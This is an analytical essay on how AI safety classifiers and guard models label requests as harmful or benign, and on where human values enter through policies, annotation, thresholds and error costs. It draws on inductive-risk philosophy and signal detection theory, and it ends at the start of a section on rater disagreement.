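# How AI safety classifiers label requests as harmful or benign, and where values enter the label

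## What a safety classifier decides and where values can enter

A safety classifier is a model, or part of one, that labels a piece of text as harmful or benign. The text can be a user's request to an AI chat system, the system's response, or both together. Companies that offer these systems use the labels to decide which requests the system answers. Some safety classifiers cover many dangers, from fraud to self-harm, and others cover only one, such as chemical weapons.

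A request's label depends on more than its words. Most people who ask "Which household cleaners should I never mix?" probably want to avoid an accident, but a correct answer also tells them how to produce a poisonous gas. If one classifier labels the question harmful and another labels it benign, the first may have mistaken a safety question for a request for a weapon. Or both may have interpreted it the same way but given different weight to the risk of misuse, because the people who built the first one worried more about the rare poisoner. The central question about any such disagreement is which explanation is correct, and it can't be answered from the labels alone because they would be the same either way.

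### Four ways to arrange the judgment

The simplest arrangement uses the chat model itself to classify requests. Its developers train it to answer some requests and decline others. The same computation produces both the judgment and the reply, so there is no separate score to inspect or threshold to adjust.

A guard model is a separate model that reads the text and returns a verdict. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes placing one in front of the chat model, where it can stop a request before the chat model does any work, or behind it, where it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on about 1.19 million labelled samples, and it can check both requests and answers, according to the team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

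A probe is much smaller. When a chat model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a classifier that takes those numbers as its input. The plainest kind averages a weighted sum over the tokens:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\right)$$

Here $x_j$ holds the activations at token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, training sets the values of $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The chat model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained more elaborate probes at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes roughly matched full language models doing the same job and cost less than a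 ten-thousandth as much to run.

A classifier can also read a written policy when it is used. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes a policy and the text to judge, and reasons about how the policy applies. OpenAI notes that an ordinary trained classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", so it has to infer the policy from labelled examples and be retrained when the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer edits the policy text instead. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for the same model, so a developer can switch to rules for teenagers without changing the model. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and the reasoning takes time and computing power.

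### From a written policy to an action

Most trained classifiers are built through a similar sequence of steps, and someone makes a choice at each one. The question about cleaners can serve as an example throughout.

Labeling starts with a written policy and the choice of which harms to list. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds classifiers from a policy that it calls a constitution. A short example about chemical weapons lists acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful, and "Explaining the properties of household chemicals" as harmless. Anthropic's post announcing the method, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a simpler example, in which the policy allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Under this policy, a question about the properties of household cleaners is benign because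 someone chose to list that topic as harmless.

Other developers use different lists. Qwen3Guard's includes copyright violation and "politically sensitive topics", which the Qwen team defines as deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a safety dataset from NVIDIA, uses 12 core categories, including profanity, and 9 finer ones. A request full of swear words can therefore be harmful under NVIDIA's list but not under a policy about chemical weapons.

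The developers then need example requests. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write them, category by category, and then made variants by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open classifier built in a similar way, sorts its examples into harmful requests, broadly benign ones, and harmless ones that lie close to a specific harm in topic or vocabulary. The question about cleaners belongs in that last group. The number of these near misses in the training data matters a good deal, because they show the classifier where the boundary between harmful and harmless lies. More distant contrasts teach it less about that boundary. The Qwen team, for instance, paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", which keeps a classifier from treating the word "make"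 as a sign of danger but does little to help it judge a question about bleach.

Each example needs a reference label, which training and scoring treat as correct. When a language model writes the examples from a policy, the label largely follows from the column that the example came from. For AEGIS2.0, NVIDIA used twelve human annotators. Each item received at least three ratings, and the majority decided the label. Agreement between annotators was about 74%. If two of three annotators call the question about cleaners safe and one calls it unsafe, the dataset records "safe" and the label doesn't show the disagreement. Where the human vote on a whole exchange was "unsafe", three language models voted on whether the response itself was harmful. Ghosh and colleagues chose those three for how well their labels correlated with those of an earlier guard model, WildGuard, so the judgments that went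 into WildGuard probably had some influence on the new labels.

Unclear cases need their own rule. *AEGIS* (2024), the forerunner of AEGIS2.0, introduced a "Needs Caution" label so that annotators did not have to call an ambiguous request unsafe. Whoever deploys the classifier can then decide whether to block or answer requests with that label. The Qwen team has a similar label, "controversial", but assigns it by comparing models. It split its training data in half, trained a strict model and a loose model on each half, and had them label the other half. Examples on which the two models disagreed were labeled controversial. The label therefore records disagreement between models trained on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, not disagreement between people. The technical report contradicts itself about which mixture makes a model strict. In a preliminary experiment, extra safe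 examples made the model more permissive, but the description of the procedure assigns extra safe examples to the strict model. In either case, changing the mixture alone changed which examples the model called unsafe, with no change to the written policy.

Training then adjusts the classifier until its scores on the examples come close to their labels, with 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. If the question about cleaners scores 0.30, the score can at best be read as a 30% chance that the labelling process would have called the question harmful, not as a 30% chance that someone gets hurt.

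A threshold turns the score into a verdict. With the threshold at 0.50 the question passes, and at 0.25 the classifier flags it. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, instead set thresholds so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Both procedures are reasonable, but neither derives the cut-off from anything in the request.

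Developers also choose what happens when a classifier flags a request. The flag may lead to a refusal, stop a response halfway through, trigger a fallback in which a less capable model answers instead, or only prompt a closer look. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues built, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger classifier, and only the larger one could cause a refusal. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on one probe. Requests that scored below the lower threshold passed, those above the upper one counted as attacks, and a language model judged those in between. If a classifier wrongly flags a request about cleaners, the user gets a refusal in a one-stage system but may notice nothing in a two-stage one.

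### Values that a chat model picks up in training

A chat model that judges requests itself doesn't go through such a visible sequence, but people's choices shape it too. One way is through preference ratings, in which raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the developers train the chat model towards answers that the second model rates highly. When a rater chooses between a plain warning about bleach and a refusal, that choice pushes the chat model slightly towards answering or refusing, without the rater writing down a rule.

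Written principles are another route. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies so that they can reason about the policies when a request arrives. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes training its chat model, Claude, on machine-written documents about the principles it has published for the model. Those principles are in *Claude's Constitution*, a much broader document than the constitutions behind Anthropic's classifiers. *Claude's Constitution* discusses almost the same question about cleaners. It suggests imagining that 1,000 people ask which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most are curious or careful, the information is easy to find, and the few who mean harm gain little from the answer, so Claude should probably say what not to combine and why. Claude should be more hesitant if someone demands step-by-step instructions for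 making such gases, even though the chemistry is the same.

That reasoning involves weighing factors the document lists, including how likely, severe and widespread the harm would be, whether the information is freely available, and whether the person consents to a risk that falls only on themselves. Claude usually cannot check what people say about themselves, but a stated reason can still make the innocent reading more likely, and if the reason is a lie, some of the responsibility shifts to the person who told it. Anthropic also counts legal, financial and reputational harm to itself. Another company, or a public library, could accept all the facts in the example and weigh them differently. Anthropic also warns that training is imperfect and that Claude may not behave as the document intends, so the text is evidence of what the company wanted and only indirect evidence of how the model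 judges.

### The basic error terms

Suppose that 100 requests arrive, that 10 of them have the reference label "harmful", and that a classifier flags 12. The figures are invented.

| | Reference label harmful | Reference label benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The 4 benign requests that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 2 harmful requests it did not flag are false negatives. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Researchers often combine the two into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.73.

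Suppose the question about cleaners is one of the 4 false positives, and a stricter group of raters labels it harmful. Precision rises to 9 out of 12, recall to 9 out of 11, and the F1 score to 0.78, although the classifier and the requests have not changed. All three scores measure agreement with the reference labels, so they are only as neutral as those labels.

### Harmful, refusable, or against the policy

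It also matters what a reference label records: whether the request is harmful, whether the system should refuse it, or whether it breaks the policy. These questions often have the same answer, and people conflate them.

A policy can forbid harmless things. OpenAI's example for gpt-oss-safeguard is a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating in the game. A policy can also leave out harmful things. Anthropic's example about chemical weapons has no category for fraud. A classifier that follows either policy exactly will appear inaccurate to anyone who scores it on harm.

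Whether to refuse a request also depends on more than how likely it is to be misused. According to *Claude's Constitution*, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one person in a million would misuse the answer. Claude may help with other tasks even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because they could do little damage.

A harmful request also does not always lead to a harmful exchange. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe, and only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. A single language model supplied the labels, and every prompt was a standalone question, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, with a gap that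 wide, a system that blocks every malicious-looking prompt will mostly block exchanges that would have ended safely.

Some tools initially keep the questions separate. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, *WildGuard* gives separate verdicts on whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. Mozilla.ai's software then reduces these to a single value, valid or not valid, and marks the exchange as not valid if the request is harmful, even if the chat model refused it.

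### Reading and weighing

In a few cases, we can tell which kind of disagreement is involved. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts controversial requests as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. Both modes use the same model and the same three-way verdict, so any difference between them is a difference in weighing. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the largest version has an F1 score of 91.4 (out of 100) in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Someone who saw only one of these benchmarks could wrongly conclude that one mode interprets requests more accurately than the other.

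*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on pairs of requests that share a topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. A harmful request can score higher than its harmless partner but lower than harmless requests on other topics. No single threshold can then separate harmful requests from harmless ones, however the operator weighs false alarms against misses, because the score lacks the necessary information.

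A classifier's errors often come from both misreading prompts and a badly placed cut-off. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Some of these flags may come from the cut-off rather than misreading, because the same work found that a threshold chosen on one dataset does not carry over to another. Resetting the threshold on the new data would correct the cut-off but would not help where the probe gives a harmful prompt and a benign one the same score.

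## Error costs, thresholds and the meaning of harm

Someone has to decide where to set a classifier's threshold. Philosophers of science debated a version of this problem long before safety classifiers existed. They asked whether a scientist can judge the evidence for a hypothesis to be good enough without also judging how bad it would be to be wrong. "This request is harmful" is also a hypothesis, and a company that refuses the request acts on that hypothesis with incomplete evidence.

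### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known form of the argument. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. In Rudner's example, we would want far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

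Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". The argument does not need numerical probabilities. Henschen notes in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk* that it still seems sound if "degree of belief" or "degree of confirmation" replaces "probability". It also applies to classifiers. A developer who flags requests about nerve agents on slight suspicion, but insults only when they are blatant, is reasoning as Rudner describes.

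One reply, proposed by Jeffrey (1956) in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, is that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. Suppose tests show how probable it is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and a probability high enough for the monkeys may be too low for the children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will let down either the physician or the veterinarian. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the veterinarian then gets the wrong answer. If the scientist reports the probability instead, both can use it to make their own decisions.

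The developer of a guard model is in much the same position as Jeffrey's scientist. If the model returns only "safe" or "unsafe", the developer has chosen the same threshold for a homework app and a team of malware analysts. Returning a score instead lets each customer choose a threshold.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report that the probability is $p$ is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is $p$, which itself requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view. He also conceded that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that it does not resemble ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation.

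Rudner's regress seems weaker for a classifier than for a person, because a probe computes its score by arithmetic and nobody has to accept anything when the result is 0.30. But people do have to accept that the scores are reliable enough to use. A team that checks its classifier on 500 examples when it could have used 50,000 has accepted the remaining uncertainty, and it would presumably accept less uncertainty for bioweapons than for spam.

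Levi (1960), in *Must the scientist make value judgements?*, rejected both positions, holding that scientists do accept hypotheses and can still be neutral about values. Audi (1982) examines his reasons in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*. Levi granted that accepting a hypothesis requires some minimum probability, but he denied that the investigator's own preferences have to set it, since shared rules of inference might do so. He also pointed out that people can accept a hypothesis without any practical aim. Audi builds on this by distinguishing whether a hypothesis is scientifically acceptable from whether it is reasonable to act on it. A scientist may accept that a drug is non-toxic, on evidence that is only just sufficient, and still oppose its general use.

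This defence fits an annotator better than a classifier in use. People who label requests for a public dataset often don't know what anyone will do with the labels, and they can follow a fixed rule such as "choose 'harmful' if that is more likely than not". Once a classifier is in use, its label triggers a refusal or some other action, so accepting the label is hardly separate from acting on it. Someone also had to choose the annotator's rule. Audi agrees that adopting a standard involves evaluation, but he sees no reason why the evaluation has to be moral. His view is plausible for a physicist's standard of proof, but harder to believe for a rule that sorts requests into those a company should worry about and those it can ignore.

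In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her case concerns the form in which these scientists must communicate their results. A guard model with three labels, such as "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", raises the same issue, because someone has to choose two cut-offs to convert a probability into a label.

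Jeffrey's division of labour also assumes that no values have gone into the probability itself. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists run risks of error much earlier, when they choose a method, describe their data and interpret them. One of her examples is a set of rat liver slides from a 1978 study by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical, in which rats received dioxin for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists reclassified the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the tumour counts changed each time although nobody had repeated the experiment. The seven pathologists in 1990 had new categories meant to make the task clearer, but they still disagreed and resorted to a majority vote.

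How a pathologist classifies borderline growths can make dioxin look safer than it is, if they are all called harmless, or more dangerous, if they are all called cancerous. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 count. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but the livers from the two higher doses were visibly poisoned, so an expert could recognise them. Douglas doesn't argue that pathologists may see whatever they like, but that they ought to consider the consequences of each mistake when a slide is ambiguous and those consequences are foreseeable.

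Annotators apply their own thresholds when they label requests as harmful or benign, so a classifier trained on their labels gives scores that partly reflect how cautious they are. Suppose all the annotators in a pool think there is a 5% chance that a certain request comes from someone who means harm. Half of them call a request harmful if the chance is above 1%, and the other half only if it is above 50%. Half of the labels will then be "harmful", and a classifier that has learned to predict the labels perfectly will give the request a score of 0.50, even though every annotator put the chance of harm at 5%. A customer who reads that score as a probability of harm and sets a cautious threshold counts caution twice, because the score already includes the annotators' caution.

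### A threshold from the costs of error

Suppose for now that we do have an honest probability. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $C_{FP}$ the cost of flagging a benign request (a false positive) and $C_{FN}$ the cost of answering a harmful one (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. If we flag the request, we have made a mistake with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. If we answer it, the expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

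$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

Adding $p\,C_{FP}$ to both sides and dividing by $C_{FP}+C_{FN}$ gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, so we flag any request that is more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

We can assign correct decisions a loss of zero without changing which decision is best. Jeffrey notes that a choice between two acts depends only on the difference between their values, so $C_{FP}$ can stand for how much worse it is to flag a benign request than to answer it. He applies the same arithmetic to Socrates' defence of inquiry in Plato's *Meno*. If knowledge is valuable enough, looking for it is rational even if there is only a one in a thousand chance that anyone can find it.

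At a threshold of 1%, it is right to flag a request with a 2% chance of being harmful, even though 49 out of 50 such flags will be false alarms. The label "harmful" then means something closer to "not worth the risk" than "probably harmful". Kubiak, Kawalec and Kiersztyn (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Hypothesis Testing, Epistemic Reliability and Pragmatic Value-Laden Asymmetric Error Risks*, study the same tension in statistics. They quote Jerzy Neyman, one of the inventors of the standard method of testing hypotheses, who held that the two kinds of error almost always differ in importance and that a good test must reflect this. They show that a test designed this way can lead to false conclusions more often than true ones. That is a defect if the goal is a true statement, but not necessarily if the goal is a good decision, and users of safety classifiers often want both from one label.

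The two costs depend on facts as well as values, so $p$ does not capture all the relevant facts. How bad it is to answer a question about poisonous gas, for example, depends partly on what the person could have found elsewhere. Two people who care equally about poisoning victims will assign different costs to a miss if only one of them believes the answer is printed on bleach bottles.

The costs also depend on what a flag does. If a miss costs 9 and refusing a benign request costs 1, the threshold is 10%. If a less capable model answers flagged requests instead, a false alarm might cost only 0.1. The threshold then drops to about 1.1%, as long as the weaker model is no more useful to an attacker than a refusal would be. The company may then flag many more requests even though it is no more worried about them than before.

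Even a published weight can be hard to interpret, such as the tenfold weight that Kramár and colleagues put on false alarms. If ten were the ratio of costs for single requests, the threshold would be 10/11, or about 91%. But suppose such a weight applies to error rates (the share of benign requests flagged and the share of attacks missed), and one request in 10,000 is an attack. Each missed attack then changes the miss rate 9,999 times as much as one false alarm changes the false-alarm rate. With the tenfold weight on false alarms, one miss still counts about 1,000 times as much as one false alarm, so the threshold is about 0.1%. A weight of ten could therefore reflect either very little concern about attacks or a great deal.

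### Sensitivity and criterion

Douglas observes that with any given test, we can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Reducing both takes a better test. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, uses one number for how well a test distinguishes signal from noise and another for how it trades one error against the other. The theory is a natural first attempt at separating a classifier's ability to detect harmful requests from how its makers weigh the errors.

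The simplest version of the theory assumes that every request gives the judge an impression of danger of some strength. The strengths follow a bell curve for benign requests and another bell curve, of the same width but further up the scale, for harmful ones. The judge says "harmful" whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the judge flags (the recall) and $F$ the share of benign requests flagged, and let $z$ convert a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Then

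$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

The sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. A positive criterion means the judge is reluctant to say "harmful".

Judges with the same sensitivity can flag very different shares of requests. At $d' = 2$, a judge with a criterion of 1 flags 50% of harmful requests and 2.3% of benign ones, while a judge with a criterion of −1 flags 97.7% of harmful requests and 50% of benign ones. Both distinguish harmful from benign requests equally well, so comparing only their false alarm rates would wrongly suggest that the second judge is far worse at it.

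The criterion that minimises expected cost follows from the threshold rule above. If $\pi$ is the share of all requests that are harmful, it is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right)$$

When the judge has a sensitivity of 2 and 10% of requests are harmful, the criterion is 1.10 if missing a harmful request is as bad as flagging a benign one. The judge then catches 46% of harmful requests and flags 1.8% of benign ones. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the criterion falls to −1.20, and the judge catches 98.6% of harmful requests but flags 57.9% of benign ones.

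But the criterion in this formula also depends on $\pi$, and how many users mean harm is a question of fact, so the criterion does not measure values alone. A criterion of 1.10 suits someone who gives the errors equal weight and thinks 10% of requests are harmful. It also suits someone who thinks half are harmful but considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss. These two people disagree about both the users and the errors, but their labels would be the same.

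Sensitivity has a different weakness. Like the F1 score, it depends on the reference labels. The invented classifier from the table of error terms has a sensitivity of 2.54, which rises to 2.74 if stricter raters relabel the question about cleaners as harmful.

### Whether "harmful" can be split

Raters can disagree about the question on cleaners because they expect different consequences. They can also agree on every consequence and still disagree about whether "harmful" is the right word. Philosophers call concepts like this thick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, applying one seems to involve both evaluation and ordinary description. "Cruel" and "generous" are thick, while "good" and "wrong" are thin because they evaluate but describe very little. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) gives the example of "open-minded",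 which describes how a person tends to behave and also praises them for it.

"Harmful" appears to work in the same way. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot to improve a leaflet calling for a strike, and that two raters both think there is a 90% chance that the strike will cost the employer money. One counts that loss as a harm. The other regards it as a legitimate means of bargaining. If $P(o)$ is the probability of an outcome $o$, and $h(o)$ is 1 when the outcome counts as harm and 0 when it doesn't, then

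$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sum_{o} P(o)\,h(o)$$

If we ignore the other outcomes, the first rater's probability of harm is 90% and the second's is zero, even though they agree about the facts and could also agree about the costs of error. This is a serious problem for Jeffrey's proposal, because a scientist who reported "the probability that this is harmful" would already have chosen $h$ for everyone.

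Magnus (2018) reports that Hilary Putnam used thick concepts to attack the distinction between fact and value in the sciences that employ them, and notes that such arguments cover only some sciences. They also cover only some classifiers. Whether a text explains how to make sarin is a mostly descriptive question, unlike whether the text is harmful.

Developers might therefore hope to replace the thick word with a technical one. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li discuss researchers who tried this with intelligence by proposing to study *g*, a statistical factor that accounts for the way people's scores on different mental tasks rise and fall together. These researchers wanted observation alone to determine what they were measuring. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li object that *g* covers only the most general of the abilities that interest researchers in the field, and that the practical uses of tests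 still influence what researchers choose to measure. The first intelligence test, for example, was used in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties.

Once a written policy lists what to flag, whether a request is on the list may be a fairly factual question. The policy does for "harmful" roughly what *g*, the general intelligence factor, was supposed to do for "intelligence". This helps because people can read the list and argue about it. However, whoever wrote the list had to make value judgments about what to include, and whoever applies it has to make more when the policy uses a word like "abusive" or "exploitative".

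A more ambitious reply is that any thick concept can be split into a description and an evaluation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* distinguishes reductive views, which accept this split, from non-reductive views, which reject it. On a simple reductive view, "harmful" means something like "leaves someone injured, poorer or distressed, and that is bad". A classifier could then estimate the descriptive part, and people could judge whether the outcome is bad.

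The best-known case against this is John McDowell's disentangling argument. If a description alone settled what counts as cruel, someone with no grasp of why cruelty matters could learn the word from examples and apply it to new cases as we do. McDowell doubted that such a person could, because the things we call cruel may have nothing in common that an outsider could pick out. Philosophers call this shapelessness, and Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, uses the argument to clarify the view that thick concepts are irreducibly thick. "Harmful" is at least as varied as "cruel". It can apply to a leaked photograph, an overfished sea or a lie to a dying patient, and it's hard to say what these share except that somebody is worse off in a way that matters.

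People who split the meaning of "harmful" into a descriptive part and an evaluative part can answer that the evaluation may be a distinct part even if it helps to select the cases. "Harmful" could mean "sets back someone's interests in a way that is bad", which has two parts even though no description alone settles what the word applies to. I think this is a decent answer to McDowell, but it does little to help anyone building a classifier. If the evaluation helps to decide which cases count, a model that estimates only the descriptive part will get some of them wrong.

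Existing guard models don't refute McDowell, even though they often label new requests as human raters would and presumably don't care about harm. They aren't outsiders in his sense, because their training labels contain the raters' evaluations and their underlying language models learned from an enormous amount of text in which people praise and blame one another. A model could have learned the evaluation along with the description.

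For practical purposes, the most promising way to split the judgment is to stop using the word. Developers could estimate the probabilities of particular outcomes and ask people how bad each outcome would be. If $L(o)$ is the loss from outcome $o$ and $B$ is the benefit that the user loses when the system refuses, the rule is to refuse when

$$\sum_{o}\left[P(o \mid \text{answer}) - P(o \mid \text{refuse})\right] L(o) > B$$

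The strike leaflet no longer causes confusion, because the raters agree on the probability that the employer loses money and differ openly over $L$. Separating the probability from $L$ works well when there are few relevant outcomes and people agree on how to describe them, as with the release of a nerve agent. It works much less well for insults or political falsehoods, where much of the dispute is about what the outcome is.

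### One set of labels, many explanations

Suppose that we have a judge's labels, from a person or a classifier, and want to recover the beliefs and costs behind them. The threshold rule can be rewritten in terms of odds. The judge flags a request when

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} > 1$$

The label depends only on the odds of harm multiplied by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If we divide the first number by 99 for every request and multiply the second by 99, all the labels stay the same. Suppose a suspicious judge considers both errors equally bad and so has a threshold of 50%, while a trusting judge considers a miss 99 times as bad and so has a threshold of 1%. If the trusting judge's odds of harm are always 1/99 of the suspicious judge's, the two will label every request the same way.

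| Request | Chance of harm, suspicious judge | Chance of harm, trusting judge | Label from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cleaners should I never mix? | 10% | 0.11% | Benign |
| How do I pick a lock? | 40% | 0.67% | Benign |
| How do I hide malware from a virus scanner? | 70% | 2.3% | Harmful |

We could not tell which judge we had even with labels for a million more requests, because the same change to the odds and the costs would fit those labels too. If the judges might also disagree about what counts as harm, even more explanations fit the labels.

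Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a related, more general result in their 2018 paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Many different pairs of a goal and a way of pursuing goals can explain the same behaviour. An agent that pursues its goal perfectly behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst way to achieve it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as the right one.

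In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) is also sceptical of choosing among theories by their simplicity. He distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample gets. When several theories fit the same data, he recommends that researchers report the whole range of answers that the data and credible assumptions allow, an approach economists call partial identification.

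Suppose that outside evidence puts the chance that a request comes from an attacker between 5% and 20%, and that a judge flags it. The judge's threshold must be below 20%, so the judge treats a miss as more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm. If the same judge passes a request for which the chance is between 2% and 10%, the threshold is at least 2%, so the judge treats a miss as at most 49 times as bad. The resulting range of 4 to 49 is wide, but it rules out a judge who gives the two errors equal weight. This assumes that the judge's beliefs fall within the ranges from the outside evidence and that the judge uses one threshold for both requests.

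Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score at best measures performance on one dataset and one task, and that any larger conclusion requires further assumptions, which researchers should state and support. To conclude from a higher F1 score that one classifier understands requests better than another, we would have to assume that both classifiers' "harmful" label means what the raters meant by it, and rule out that the gap comes from the thresholds their developers chose.

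### Observations that would narrow the range

The simplest addition is to ask the judge for a probability along with each label. If a judge flags a request that it rates at 30% and passes one that it rates at 10%, its threshold lies between the two, so it treats a miss as between 2.3 and 9 times as bad as a false alarm. The question should name an outcome, such as "How likely is it that this person will poison someone?", because asking for the probability of "harm" reintroduces the thick concept.

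Stated numbers are imperfect evidence of belief. Jeffrey makes this point about betting odds, which he compares to the mercury in a thermometer because both are reliable signs only within a certain range. A chat model's stated number may also be badly calibrated and may have little to do with whatever makes the model refuse.

Experimenters can also keep the requests the same and change the stated consequences of a flag, telling the judge in one condition that it leads to a refusal and in another that it leads to a quick human check. Like Jeffrey's vaccine example, this design has one hypothesis and two uses for it. If the judge is only weighing the errors differently, its stated probabilities should stay the same while its labels change. The shares of harmful and benign requests that it flags should also move along a single curve. At a sensitivity of 2, the curve includes the points where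 the judge flags 50% of harmful requests and 2.3% of benign ones, 84% and 16%, and 98% and 50%. If the judge moves from 50% and 2.3% to 84% and 5%, it has become better at telling the requests apart, which a change in caution cannot explain. Asking a model to answer as a particular kind of person is a less precise test, since a persona may change the model's assumptions about users as well as the weight it gives to each error.

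Matched requests differ in only one feature. If that feature clearly affects the danger, as the quantity of a chemical might, and a judge gives both requests the same label whatever error costs the experimenters set, it has probably missed the difference. If two requests are equally likely to cause equally severe losses, but to different people, different labels suggest that the judge gives more weight to one group's losses. It helps to ask for probabilities here too, since the judge may predict greater losses for one group.

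Good pairs of requests are hard to write because one added detail can affect the label in two ways. Adding "I teach chemistry" to the question about cleaners makes an innocent purpose more likely. It also makes wrongly labeling the request benign less serious to a judge who thinks that people who lie about their purpose take on some of the blame. If the label changes, the cause could be the judge's beliefs about the purpose, its view of how serious the error would be, or both.

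## How people disagree when they label requests

Many of the reference labels that developers use to train and score safety classifiers come from human raters, who often disagree. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that raters' beliefs and identities affect which language they label as toxic. A year later, Lora Aroyo and colleagues released DICES, a dataset on chatbot safety that records each rater's verdicts along with the rater's age, gender, ethnicity and education. In one part, 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations. In another, 119 people in the United States or India judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received about 52 verdicts.

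The users in DICES were trying to provoke the chatbot, but nobody selected the conversations for being borderline. That makes it hard to study the cases where people with different values are most likely to disagree.

### A hundred raters and 150 prompts

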